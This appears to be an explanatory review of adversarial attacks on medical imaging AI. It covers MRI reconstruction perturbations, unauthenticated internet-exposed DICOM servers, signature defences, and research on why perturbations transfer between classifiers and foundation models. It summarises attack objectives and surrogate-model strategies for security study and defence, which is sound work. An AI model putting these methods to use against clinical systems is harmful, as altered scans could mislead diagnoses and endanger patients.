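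An MRI scanner measures the strengths of many wave patterns that together make up an image, and software reconstructs the image from these measurements. A complete set would take hours to collect, so scanners skip many of the measurements, and some reconstruction software uses a neural network to fill in what is missing. An attacker who changed the raw measurements could make that network add a false structure to the image that both the radiologist and the diagnostic model use.

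Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tested this on two reconstruction networks, U-Net and VarNet, using public knee and brain scans. They tried to make the network draw a short white line in the middle of the image by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{\lVert m\odot(F(z+\delta)-y_t)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert m\rVert_1}+\frac{\lVert(1-m)\odot(F(z+\delta)-F(z))\rVert_2^2}{\lVert 1-m\rVert_1}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

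Here $z$ is the raw data, $\delta$ is the change to it and $F$ is the reconstruction network. The picture $y_t$ is the normal reconstruction with the line added, and the mask $m$ is 1 where the line goes and 0 elsewhere. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the line appears, and the second is small when the rest of the picture stays the same.

The table compares images made with and without the perturbation. The figures are normalised errors, where 0 means the two images are identical. The simple reconstruction uses the same raw data but no neural network.

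| Network and scans | Simple reconstruction | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The damage often spread well beyond the line. In some images, knee joints changed shape or brains gained folds that did not exist. This makes the networks look fragile, but it also means the attacker had limited control over the result. The researchers judged the distortions plausible without asking radiologists. They also tried to detect attacks by comparing each image with one from an older reconstruction method, but three standard measures of image quality gave almost the same range of values for attacked and normal scans.

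*The troublesome kernel* offers an explanation for such instability. Suppose two patients' anatomies, $x$ and $x'$, differ by a small lesion that shows up mainly in the skipped measurements. The scanner records $Ax$ and $Ax'$, which differ by at most a small amount $\eta$. If a method $\Psi$ reconstructs both patients to within $\eta$, then

$$\lVert\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert x-x'\rVert-2\eta$$

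If the lesion has size 1 and $\eta$ is 0.01, a method that is accurate for both patients has to change the image by at least 0.98 when the measurements change by 0.01. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) argues that any such method must be unstable at those measurements.

### Could ordinary noise do the same?

Researchers disagree about how likely such perturbations are without an attacker. Buğday and colleagues conclude that noise alone can easily produce false structures. Their experiment does not show this, because they searched for each perturbation over 150 steps and did not report a test with random noise of the same size.

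In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT and found that tiny perturbations could produce severe false details. They also added small symbols to the scans to see whether the networks would reproduce them. One network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, reproduced none of them. Another reproduced them all but was highly unstable to tiny perturbations. They left open whether the resulting errors are rare, writing that finding out would require extensive tests of each network with each scanning pattern.

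Five of the networks could accept a different number of measurements than they were trained on, and three of those produced worse images when given more, even without any perturbation. This was the clearest accidental failure, and it means that a hospital that chose a slower, more thorough scan could get a worse picture.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) tested more than 25 networks in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They objected that Antun and colleagues had computed perturbations only against the neural networks, then applied the same perturbations to an older method. Genzel and colleagues instead computed the worst perturbation they could find for each method. In every setting, at least some networks were as robust as the older method, and all the networks performed well under random noise. Training on noiseless data could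 make a network unstable, but adding random noise to the training data effectively corrected this.

They did not claim that every network is stable, so their results do not contradict the failures in the other two studies. But the results do suggest that ordinary scanner noise would rarely produce the worst case. A deliberate attacker would need access to the raw data before reconstruction, as in the attacks on camera processors, and the attack studied here also required the network's weights. Someone with that much access to a scanner could probably alter the finished image more precisely.

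### Servers that anyone can reach

Outsiders can reach some archives without entering a hospital. *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (Yazdanmehr, 2023) reports that the older count of 45 million exposed images, which Bortsova and colleagues cite, covered more than 2,140 servers in 67 countries.

Yaben, Elzer and colleagues scanned the internet in January 2026 for *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) and found 6,646 addresses that appeared to run DICOM services. Of these, 2,625 were probably decoys set up to study attackers, or other false results. Of the remaining 4,021 addresses, 3,979 accepted a connection without a password or other credentials. None of those 3,979 used encryption, and 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

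The number of open servers seems to have grown, though part of the increase may come from differences between the scans. A 2016 scan found 804 servers that accepted outside DICOM connections, according to AuntMinnie's *Unprotected image servers remain a global problem*. HIPAA Journal reports that the security company TrendAI found 3,627 exposed servers in more than 100 countries, a number close to Yaben and colleagues' total.

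Yaben and colleagues could link only five of these servers' addresses to hospitals and others to several clinics. For ethical reasons, they did not look at any images. They reject the idea that most of the servers hold only test data, because Yazdanmehr had found over 16 million personal records on a similar number of servers. About half the services had disappeared by April, but the researchers attribute this mostly to temporary installations and changing addresses. Warning the owners and suppliers led to few repairs.

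An open server could allow tampering as well as theft. Yaben and colleagues installed six archive and viewing products and found that, with basic settings, anyone who connected could use the full range of DICOM commands, including the one that stores new images. They ran two decoy servers for 324 days and recorded 15 attempts to list all patients. Twelve came from an academic institution that describes its network scans as harmless. The decoys imitated only some DICOM commands, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone is trying to alter images.

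Official warnings cover both scanners and image archives. Mirsky and colleagues note that in 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed flaws in Philips Brilliance CT scanners that took little skill to exploit, including passwords built into the software. In November 2026, *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported the recall of a widely used image archive over a critical security flaw. SIIM's *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* presents recommendations written with the American College of Radiology and lists data integrity and patient safety as concerns.

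### What encryption and signatures stop

Encrypting the link between scanner and archive would have stopped the device that Mirsky and colleagues installed, if each end also checked the other's identity. It would not stop someone who controlled the workstation or the archive, because both handle the scan unencrypted. Encrypting stored files protects them if a thief takes the disk, but the archive still decrypts them for anyone who logs in with a stolen password.

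A digital signature makes later changes to a scan detectable. The scanner's software computes a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does, and signs it with a private key. Viewing software or a diagnostic model can then check the file with the matching public key. An attacker can compute a new hash for an altered scan but cannot sign it without the private key. The unsigned hash that Finlayson and colleagues proposed works only if the hospital keeps it where the attacker can't replace it.

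DICOM files can already hold digital signatures, and some archive suppliers offer them, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use them. The software that opens a scan has to check the signature and treat a missing signature as a failure, because otherwise an attacker could delete it. The signature also has to cover header fields such as pixel width. An archive that recompresses images would break valid signatures, and staff might learn to ignore the warnings.

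A signature shows only that the file has not changed since someone signed it. If the archive had signed each scan on arrival, it would also have signed any scan that the hidden device had already altered. The table covers attackers who do not have the signing key.

| Where the attacker alters the scan | Encrypted link | Signature from the scanner | Signature from the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, before reconstruction | No help | No help | No help |
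| Scanner's workstation, before signing | No help | No help | No help |
| Link to the archive | Prevents it | Reveals it | No help |
| Archive, after signing | No help | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Infected viewing software | No help | No help | No help |

There is no protection against the attack in the last row because infected software can check a genuine file and then display something else. A diagnostic model that received the file separately would still get the genuine scan, and a difference between its result and the radiologist's reading might reveal the attack.

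Some methods look for signs of tampering in the image itself. A digital watermark, a faint hidden signal that tampering damages, can show which part of a scan changed, but it adds noise that might interfere with diagnosis. Other methods look for breaks in a camera's characteristic noise pattern. Mirsky and colleagues tried one on their altered CTs, but it did not work without modification because CT reconstruction changes the noise.

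## Why one perturbation can fool several models

Unlike a painted-in tumour, an adversarial perturbation depends on a model's weights. Two separately trained networks can have completely different weights, so it isn't obvious why a perturbation computed on a surrogate should also fool the target. Researchers have proposed several explanations and tested them mostly on handwritten digits and photographs.

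### When two gradients agree

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's loss. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_s)$ to the image. Over a short distance the target's loss is roughly linear, so it rises by about

$$\Delta \ell_t \approx \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(g_s)\cdot g_t \ \le\ \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert_1$$

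The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The right-hand side, $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $g_t$, is the gain from attacking the target directly.

For example, a three-pixel image might have loss gradients $g_s = (3, -2, 1)$ on the source model and $g_t = (2, -1, -1)$ on the target. The attacker uses $g_s$ to brighten the first and third pixels and darken the second, each by $\varepsilon$. This raises the target's loss by $\varepsilon(2 + 1 - 1) = 2\varepsilon$. A direct attack on the target would also darken the third pixel and raise the loss by $4\varepsilon$, so the transferred attack has half the effect.

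Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same result for several kinds of limit. If the limit applies to the perturbation's overall length (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), the transferred attack's share of the direct gain is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$R = \frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert_2\,\lVert g_t\rVert_2}$$

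In the three-pixel example, the cosine $R$ is 0.76. Demontis and colleagues measured $R$ between pairs of classifiers that told handwritten 8s from 9s, and found that the higher it was, the closer the transferred attack came to the direct one. An attacker can't calculate $R$ beforehand, because that requires the target's gradient.

A real image has so many pixels that weak agreement between models can be enough for one perturbation to fool them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a direct attack's gain grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The typical effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. In the earlier example of a 224 by 224 image, the attack's gain was about 10 and the typical effect of noise was about 0.04.

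Now suppose all the gradients in that image are equally large and the surrogate gives the right direction for only 55% of the pixels. The wrong 45% cancel most of the effect, leaving a tenth of the direct gain. This remaining rise of 1.0 in the loss would still be about 22 times the typical effect of noise, and would lower the probability of a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.33.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried training a digit classifier on noisy images. Their ordinary classifier misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Training with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to every pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training on attacked images lowered it to 17.9%.

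Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear, and that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. If so, different models should make the same mistakes. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread a perturbed digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% when a strongly nonlinear model replaced the linear one. The researchers acknowledged that this left some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

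The claim about linearity has held up less well than the formula. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The formula is still a useful approximation for small changes, but it doesn't explain why separately trained networks should have similar gradients.

### Overlapping regions of error

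Models need not agree exactly for one perturbation to fool several of them, because each image has many successful perturbations. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions an attacker could use. If an attack needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest possible increase in the model's loss, up to $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions will work. For example, an attack that needs a fifth of the maximum has up to 25.

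In one study using handwritten digits, an average of 44 perturbation directions fooled a simple network, and 25 of them also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the 44 directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two convolutional networks, the type more common in imaging, shared far fewer directions. About 15 fooled the first network, and only about two of those also fooled the second.

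Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image had to move before each model changed its answer. In the direction of an attack, the first network changed its answer at an average distance of 1.64, and a second, undefended network did so within about 0.32 of that point. The attacks moved images by 5, usually well past the points where both networks changed their answers.

These measurements don't explain why the overlap occurs, but the same paper shows that it is not inevitable. A linear and a quadratic model both told 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and matching signs in 7s. A quadratic model can use the sign of the two pixels' product to identify the digit, but a linear model can't. Both models remained easy to fool, but attacks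 no longer transferred between them.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

The altered pixels suggest that whether a perturbation transfers between models depends on which clues the models use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary images contain many patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. They call such a pattern non-robust if a small permitted perturbation can remove or reverse its correlation with the correct label. Because training rewards accuracy, separately trained models will tend to learn the same non-robust patterns, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool all the models that learned them.

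Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training picture until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When each true class always received the same wrong label, so that visible shapes were consistently misleading, accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify normal photographs.

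Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on pictures perturbed using a ResNet-50 and relabelled in this fixed way. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that attacks from the ResNet-50 fooled most often. Their theory predicts this, but five architectures is a small sample, and some might simply resemble a ResNet-50 in other ways.

The theory doesn't cover every perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that did not transfer and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that perturbations transfer better the more they alter predictive patterns in the data.

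Models can also learn the same patterns but arrange them differently internally. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) starts from the idea that a network represents more patterns than it has internal dimensions, so the patterns overlap and changing one disturbs others, which an attacker can exploit. If one network's internal arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, the best attacks on the two are identical, because rotation leaves all the overlaps unchanged. In experiments, 98% of attacks transferred when all the patterns in the training data were correlated, 33% when they were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated. Presumably, networks arrange patterns more similarly when the patterns are correlated.

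### Architecture, starting weights and data

The assumptions built into an architecture, called its inductive bias, affect which patterns a model learns. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This assumes that useful patterns are local and mean the same thing wherever they appear. On a chest X-ray, an early layer can easily detect the edge of a rib, but only later layers, which combine information from a wider area, can compare the two lungs.

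A vision transformer uses attention instead. It typically cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 square patches and updates each patch with a weighted average over all of them:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{196} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a list of numbers describing patch $j$, and $z_i$ is the new description of patch $i$. The weight $a_{ij}$ depends on the contents of both patches, so even the first layer can relate one lung to the other. But the network has to learn from data which relations matter.

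Two convolutional networks may rely on similar local textures even if they started from different random weights and were trained on entirely different images. Networks adapted from the same pretrained model can also keep patterns it learned from everyday photographs. Shared training data also makes networks similar, because any architecture can use the same faint clues in the images.

The largest attempt to separate these causes comes from deepfake detection. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated images of faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (everyday photographs or face recognition) and five training sets. They tested all 3,540 pairings of a surrogate with a different target. Perturbations were limited to 8/255, and the attack success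 rate was the share of previously detected fakes that the target classified as authentic after the attack.

The table shows the increase in success rate, in percentage points, when the surrogate and target shared one characteristic, with the others held fixed. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks. CW-EOT optimizes a perturbation to work on slightly rotated, shifted, resized and noisy copies of the image.

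| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All three causes matter, but their order of importance depends on the attack. Perhaps the random changes in CW-EOT remove details that only one architecture responds to, leaving patterns that come from the data. Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients, so they could not test such explanations.

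The rows of the table also do not fully separate the causes. Most pairs in the pretraining row had different architectures, so they shared the kind of pretraining but could not have started from identical weights. Some pairs in the top row shared both their architecture and their starting weights. The researchers also trained each network only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary by chance.

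On average, a surrogate's attacks succeeded only 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT, but different surrogates fooled the target on different images. When Mamede and colleagues excluded surrogates with the target's architecture or its full training data, at least one attack from the remaining surrogates fooled the target on 64.5% of images. A real attacker would do worse without a way to find out which perturbation worked on each image. Still, a low success rate from one surrogate is poor evidence that a model is safe.

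### Why transfer can be one-sided

If the two models in the three-pixel example are swapped, a perturbation computed from $g_t$ raises the other model's loss by $\varepsilon(3 + 2 - 1) = 4\varepsilon$, twice the gain in the original direction. Similarity alone can't explain this difference because, as *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) notes, similarity is symmetrical. If A's decision boundary is close to B's, B's is equally close to A's. Shared fragile patterns can't explain the difference either, unless one model relies on them more than the other.

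How well a perturbation transfers depends partly on the size of the target's gradient. When the perturbation's overall length is limited to $\varepsilon$, the gain is $\varepsilon R\lVert g_t\rVert_2$. The cosine $R$ between the two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the target, so the model with the larger gradient is easier to fool. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) tested this on pairs of small networks. Attacks transferred much more evenly in both directions when the two gradients were similar in size, and a curve based on the target's gradient size explained 93% of the variation in transfer.

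Transfer also depends on the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues compared simple and complex versions of each type of classifier, and attacks computed on the simple versions generally transferred better. A complex surrogate's loss can have many small peaks caused by quirks of its training data, and an attack may stop at a peak that the target's loss doesn't share. Simple surrogates worked well even when trained on a fifth of the available data, none of which the target had seen. The models in that study were very small by current standards, but *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a minimum level of transfer that rises with the surrogate's smoothness and with the similarity between its gradients and the target's.

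The asymmetry is easy to see with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist perturbed images. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) computed perturbations on small networks and tested them on larger ones, using 2,000 everyday photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy on the attacked photographs, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

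| Surrogate's training | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks from ordinary networks worked poorly on defended ones, while attacks from defended networks worked well on ordinary ones. Smaller gradients in the defended targets would explain the first result, and smoother losses in the defended surrogates would explain the second. Neither explains why attacks transferred so well between defended networks. The simplest version of the fragile-pattern theory would predict the opposite, since adversarial training discourages reliance on fragile patterns. A perturbation budget of 16/255 may be large enough to alter sturdier patterns as well.

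*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives a likely reason. Adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive to similar parts of an image even when their architectures differed, but there was almost no such similarity when either classifier in a pair was an ordinary one. Plain PGD transferred between the adversarially trained classifiers about as well as an attack designed for transfer.

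Other differences in training can also make transfer one-sided, as *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) found between federated and centrally trained models. But among the 60 deepfake detectors, no architecture type, kind of pretraining or training set consistently made a better surrogate. The results on adversarial training are the most troubling for hospitals, because if several vendors adopted this same defence, an attacker who obtained one vendor's model might have a better surrogate for all the others.

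## What shared weights, data and architectures do to transfer in medical imaging

Among the 60 deepfake detectors, the attack used determined whether a shared architecture or shared pretraining helped the attacker more. In medical imaging, the kind of image seems to matter at least as much. Bortsova and colleagues varied the starting weights, training images and architecture in three medical fields, and their order of importance changed from field to field.

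### Retinas, chests and lymph nodes

The experiments used public image collections. The models had to detect diabetic eye disease that needs a referral in retinal photographs, 14 abnormalities in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. Each model was an Inception-v3 or a DenseNet-121, two common convolutional networks, and started training from either ImageNet weights or random ones. The attacker could not query the target model and aimed to cause any kind of error.

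Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, so the perturbation budget of 0.02 was 1% of the range, or about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image. The researchers chose it by eye as the largest budget that kept the changes subtle in all three kinds of image, though the changes were visible on X-rays.

Shuffling the pixels of each perturbation, which keeps every value but destroys the pattern, tested whether the attacks did more than add noise. In the one-step attack, the real perturbation lowered the eye model's AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled one lowered it only to 0.85. Shuffled noise caused no measurable loss in the other two models. At three times the perturbation budget, shuffled noise alone reduced the eye model's AUC to 0.73. In a study with a larger budget and no such control, damage from ordinary noise could be mistaken for a successful attack.

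The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over the two architectures and over one-step and PGD attacks. In these tests, the surrogate and target were trained on the same images.

| Architecture | Target started from | Surrogate started from | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
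| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate and target eye models had the same architecture and were both pretrained on ImageNet, the attack made the target rank practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. Their identical starting weights could alone explain this result. However, attacks between pretrained Inception and DenseNet models, which cannot share weights, still lowered the AUC to 0.24. Bortsova and colleagues infer that both networks keep some of the patterns they learned from ImageNet's photographs. Attacks from a surrogate that started from random weights were much weaker, lowering the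 pretrained eye model's AUC only to 0.80.

For lymph nodes, by contrast, attacks transferred better between two randomly initialised models than between two pretrained ones. Pretraining had raised AUC by 0.08 for eyes and 0.03 for X-rays but had not improved accuracy on lymph nodes. The researchers suggest that a network retains more of its pretraining when that pretraining is useful. The three fields fit this idea, but three is a small sample, and the idea doesn't explain why pretraining would weaken transfer on lymph nodes rather than leave it unchanged.

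### Training on different patients

A hospital's training images are often private, so Bortsova and colleagues also split each collection into two halves with no patients in common, then trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other. The next table combines this experiment with the previous one and shows how much each single difference between surrogate and target raised the target's AUC under attack. A larger number means that the difference weakened the attack more.

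| Target started from | What differed in the surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Starting weights | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet | Architecture | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Random | Starting weights | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Random | Architecture | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Random | Training images | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Training the surrogate and target models on different patients weakened the attack in all three fields, even though both halves of the data came from the same collection. Halving the surrogate's training set weakened it further, at least for eyes, where the model's AUC under attack rose from 0.56 to 0.75, compared with its normal 0.86. When the architectures already differed, also changing the training images made a substantial difference only for eyes.

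These experiments used randomly initialised models, but a hospital with few images of its own would probably start from public weights. To imitate that situation, the researchers trained target models on a tenth of one half of the data, which left about 3,900 eye images, 4,000 X-rays and 14,900 lymph-node images. They attacked these targets with surrogates trained on all of the other half.

The pretrained eye model fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture, and to 0.45 when the architectures differed, so private images gave it little protection. The pretrained X-ray model fell only from 0.69 to 0.58, and the lymph-node model from 0.79 to 0.73. It isn't clear how much of that resistance came from the private images and how much from the small training set, because the experiment changed both.

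The attacks hardly affected randomly initialised models trained on the small sets. For eyes, the AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.60. But a model with an AUC of 0.61 is of little use to a clinic even without an attack, so this protection sacrifices a lot of accuracy.

### Attack patterns computed from photographs

If medical models keep patterns from everyday photographs, an attacker might be able to create an attack using photographs instead of scans. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, tested this with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, instead of computing a new one for each patient.

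The researchers took networks pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to skin lesions, chest X-rays or OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They then computed patterns from 100,000 photographs, using the medical model's gradients. An attacker therefore needs the model's weights but doesn't need medical images. Some developers publish their weights, and the researchers give the example of COVID-Net, an open-source model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

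For skin lesions and X-rays, the patterns were 4% of the size of an average image, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel values. On an Inception-v3 network, they changed the predicted label for about 80% of skin images and 50% of X-rays. A somewhat larger pattern changed the label for 40% to 60% of OCT scans. In an earlier paper, *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021), the same group computed patterns from medical images. Those patterns changed 92% of the skin labels and 82% of the X-ray labels, while random patterns of the same size changed 14% and 2%.

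The 50% for X-rays understates the attack's effect because half of the test X-rays were normal to begin with. The pattern made the network label nearly every X-ray normal, including nearly all the pneumonia cases. The network had labelled about 80% of the photographs "pneumonia", and the algorithm tries to change as many labels as possible, so it found a pattern that pushes images towards "normal".

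Patterns made from photographs to produce one chosen label often worked as well as those made from medical images. When the chosen label was "normal", they succeeded on 94% to 100% of X-rays across three architectures, compared with about 55% for random patterns. But on a VGG16 network, a pattern made from photographs got only 10.5% of skin images labelled as melanoma, compared with 8.8% for random noise and 97.6% for a pattern made from skin images.

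Minagi and colleagues blame the starting weights, which were trained on photographs. To test this, they trained Inception-v3 from random weights and attacked it with patterns twice as large. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed.

| Pattern computed from | Skin lesions | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7 | 74.5 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0 | 75.3 | 22.2 |
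| Random noise | 7.3 | 9.9 | 0.4 |

Only the skin results clearly support their explanation, because photographs became much less useful to the attacker there while medical images stayed just as useful. On X-rays, patterns made from either kind of image became about half as effective, which suggests the network was harder to fool in general. On OCT scans, photographs worked as well as medical images against a network that had never been trained on a photograph.

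In their earlier study, Hirano and colleagues attacked seven architectures and found all of them vulnerable, but the architectures often made different mistakes. Under attack, Inception-v3 assigned most skin lesions to one of two uncommon classes, while VGG16 called most of them benign keratoses. The researchers computed each pattern on the same network they attacked, so these results do not directly measure transfer. They do suggest that, on an unfamiliar architecture, an attacker would find it harder to cause one particular wrong diagnosis than to cause any error at all.

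### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest transfer rates. The researchers tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on skin, tissue, retinal and chest X-ray images, using seven attacks and five perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They defined the attack success rate as the share of inputs that the target misclassified after the attack. When surrogate and target differed, the rate was 72% to 82% among the convolutional networks and 91% to 93% among the transformers. Of the convolutional networks, ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool and Inception-v3 the easiest.

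These numbers are much weaker evidence than they look. To isolate the effect of architecture, Curl and colleagues used ImageNet weights and did not train the networks on the medical images, so the networks had not learned to diagnose anything. A network that guesses among nine tissue types will be wrong 89% of the time without an attack, and the definition of a successful attack does not exclude images that the network already got wrong.

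Raising the perturbation budget sixteenfold increased the average transfer rate among convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%, and the rate among transformers hardly changed. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success depends little on perturbation size. A simpler explanation is that many of the errors had nothing to do with the perturbation. This can't be the full explanation, because white-box attacks on the convolutional networks succeeded more often, 93% to 94% of the time.

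The study also tested transfer only within each family, so it doesn't show whether a transformer would resist an attack computed on a convolutional network. Because all seven networks had ImageNet weights, the study also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

One of the seven attacks combined gradients from several surrogates and reached 92.3% in the black-box tests, compared with about 81% for each of the others. But Curl and colleagues describe this attack as using all the models in a family, which would include the target and make the attack at least partly white-box. Consistent with this, its white-box rate was almost the same, at 93.4%.

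In another odd result on the chest X-rays, transformers failed on 100% of the images, while transfer among convolutional networks succeeded on only 52.8%. The researchers think this is because one X-ray can have several correct labels, but it could also reflect how an untrained classifier happens to behave on that collection.

### One public encoder at many sites

Many newer medical models combine a large public encoder, which produces the embeddings, with a smaller part that each developer trains. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker needs more than the public encoder to attack models built on it.

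SAM, the Segment Anything Model, outlines objects in photographs. The target was a medical version that outlines organs on abdominal CT. Its developers had added a small number of trainable weights to the encoder and fully retrained the part that draws the outlines. The attacker had the public SAM and the CT image to alter, but did not know the target's task or have its training data.

Xia and colleagues graded the model's outlines with the Dice score, which is 100 for an exact match with the correct outline and 0 for no overlap. Without an attack, the medical model scored 81.9. Five older attacks, with a budget of 10/255, lowered the score to between 25.7 and 43.2, and the researchers' own method lowered it to 5.2.

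The older attacks lost strength because adapting a network changes its gradient. A network's gradient is a product of one derivative per layer. Let $J_i$ be the derivative of layer $i$ in the public model, and $H_i$ the change that adaptation made to it. With $m$ layers, the gradients of the target and the surrogate differ by

$$g_t-g_s=\nabla L\cdot\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}(J_i+H_i)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}J_i\right)$$

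Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's final output. Small changes can build up through the product, although real changes would partly cancel. If each of 12 layers increased its contribution by 5%, the product would grow by about 80%, since $1.05^{12} \approx 1.80$.

The attacker doesn't know any $H_i$, so Xia and colleagues added random noise to the layers' contributions while they computed the perturbation. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions of the encoder, one of which may resemble the target. Adding this noise alone to one of the older attacks lowered the Dice score from 40.8 to 6.3. Using a universal pattern learned from 20,000 photographs as the starting point lowered it only to 37.5.

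This is good evidence that a public encoder can be a weak point for the models built on it. The case favours the attacker, though, because the developers had left most of the encoder's weights unchanged. A hospital that retrained the whole encoder on its own scans might end up with a model less similar to the public one. But Bortsova and colleagues retrained whole networks, and the shared starting point still left their eye models highly vulnerable to attack.

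### Foundation models with different weights

A hospital that uses a different encoder from its neighbour may still be vulnerable to attacks developed on the neighbour's encoder. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed a single pattern on the foundation model UNI2-h and added it to images for six other models. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on embeddings of clean images to recognise nine types of colorectal tissue.

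Their attack needs no diagnostic labels, because the pattern is computed only to make an altered image's embedding as different as possible from the original's. The computation used 900 images and took about 13 minutes on one desktop graphics card. During it, the researchers randomly hid parts of the pattern and left out the gradients that pass through the attention weights. These steps made the attack weaker on UNI2-h and stronger on the other models, presumably because the pattern depended less on features specific to UNI2-h.

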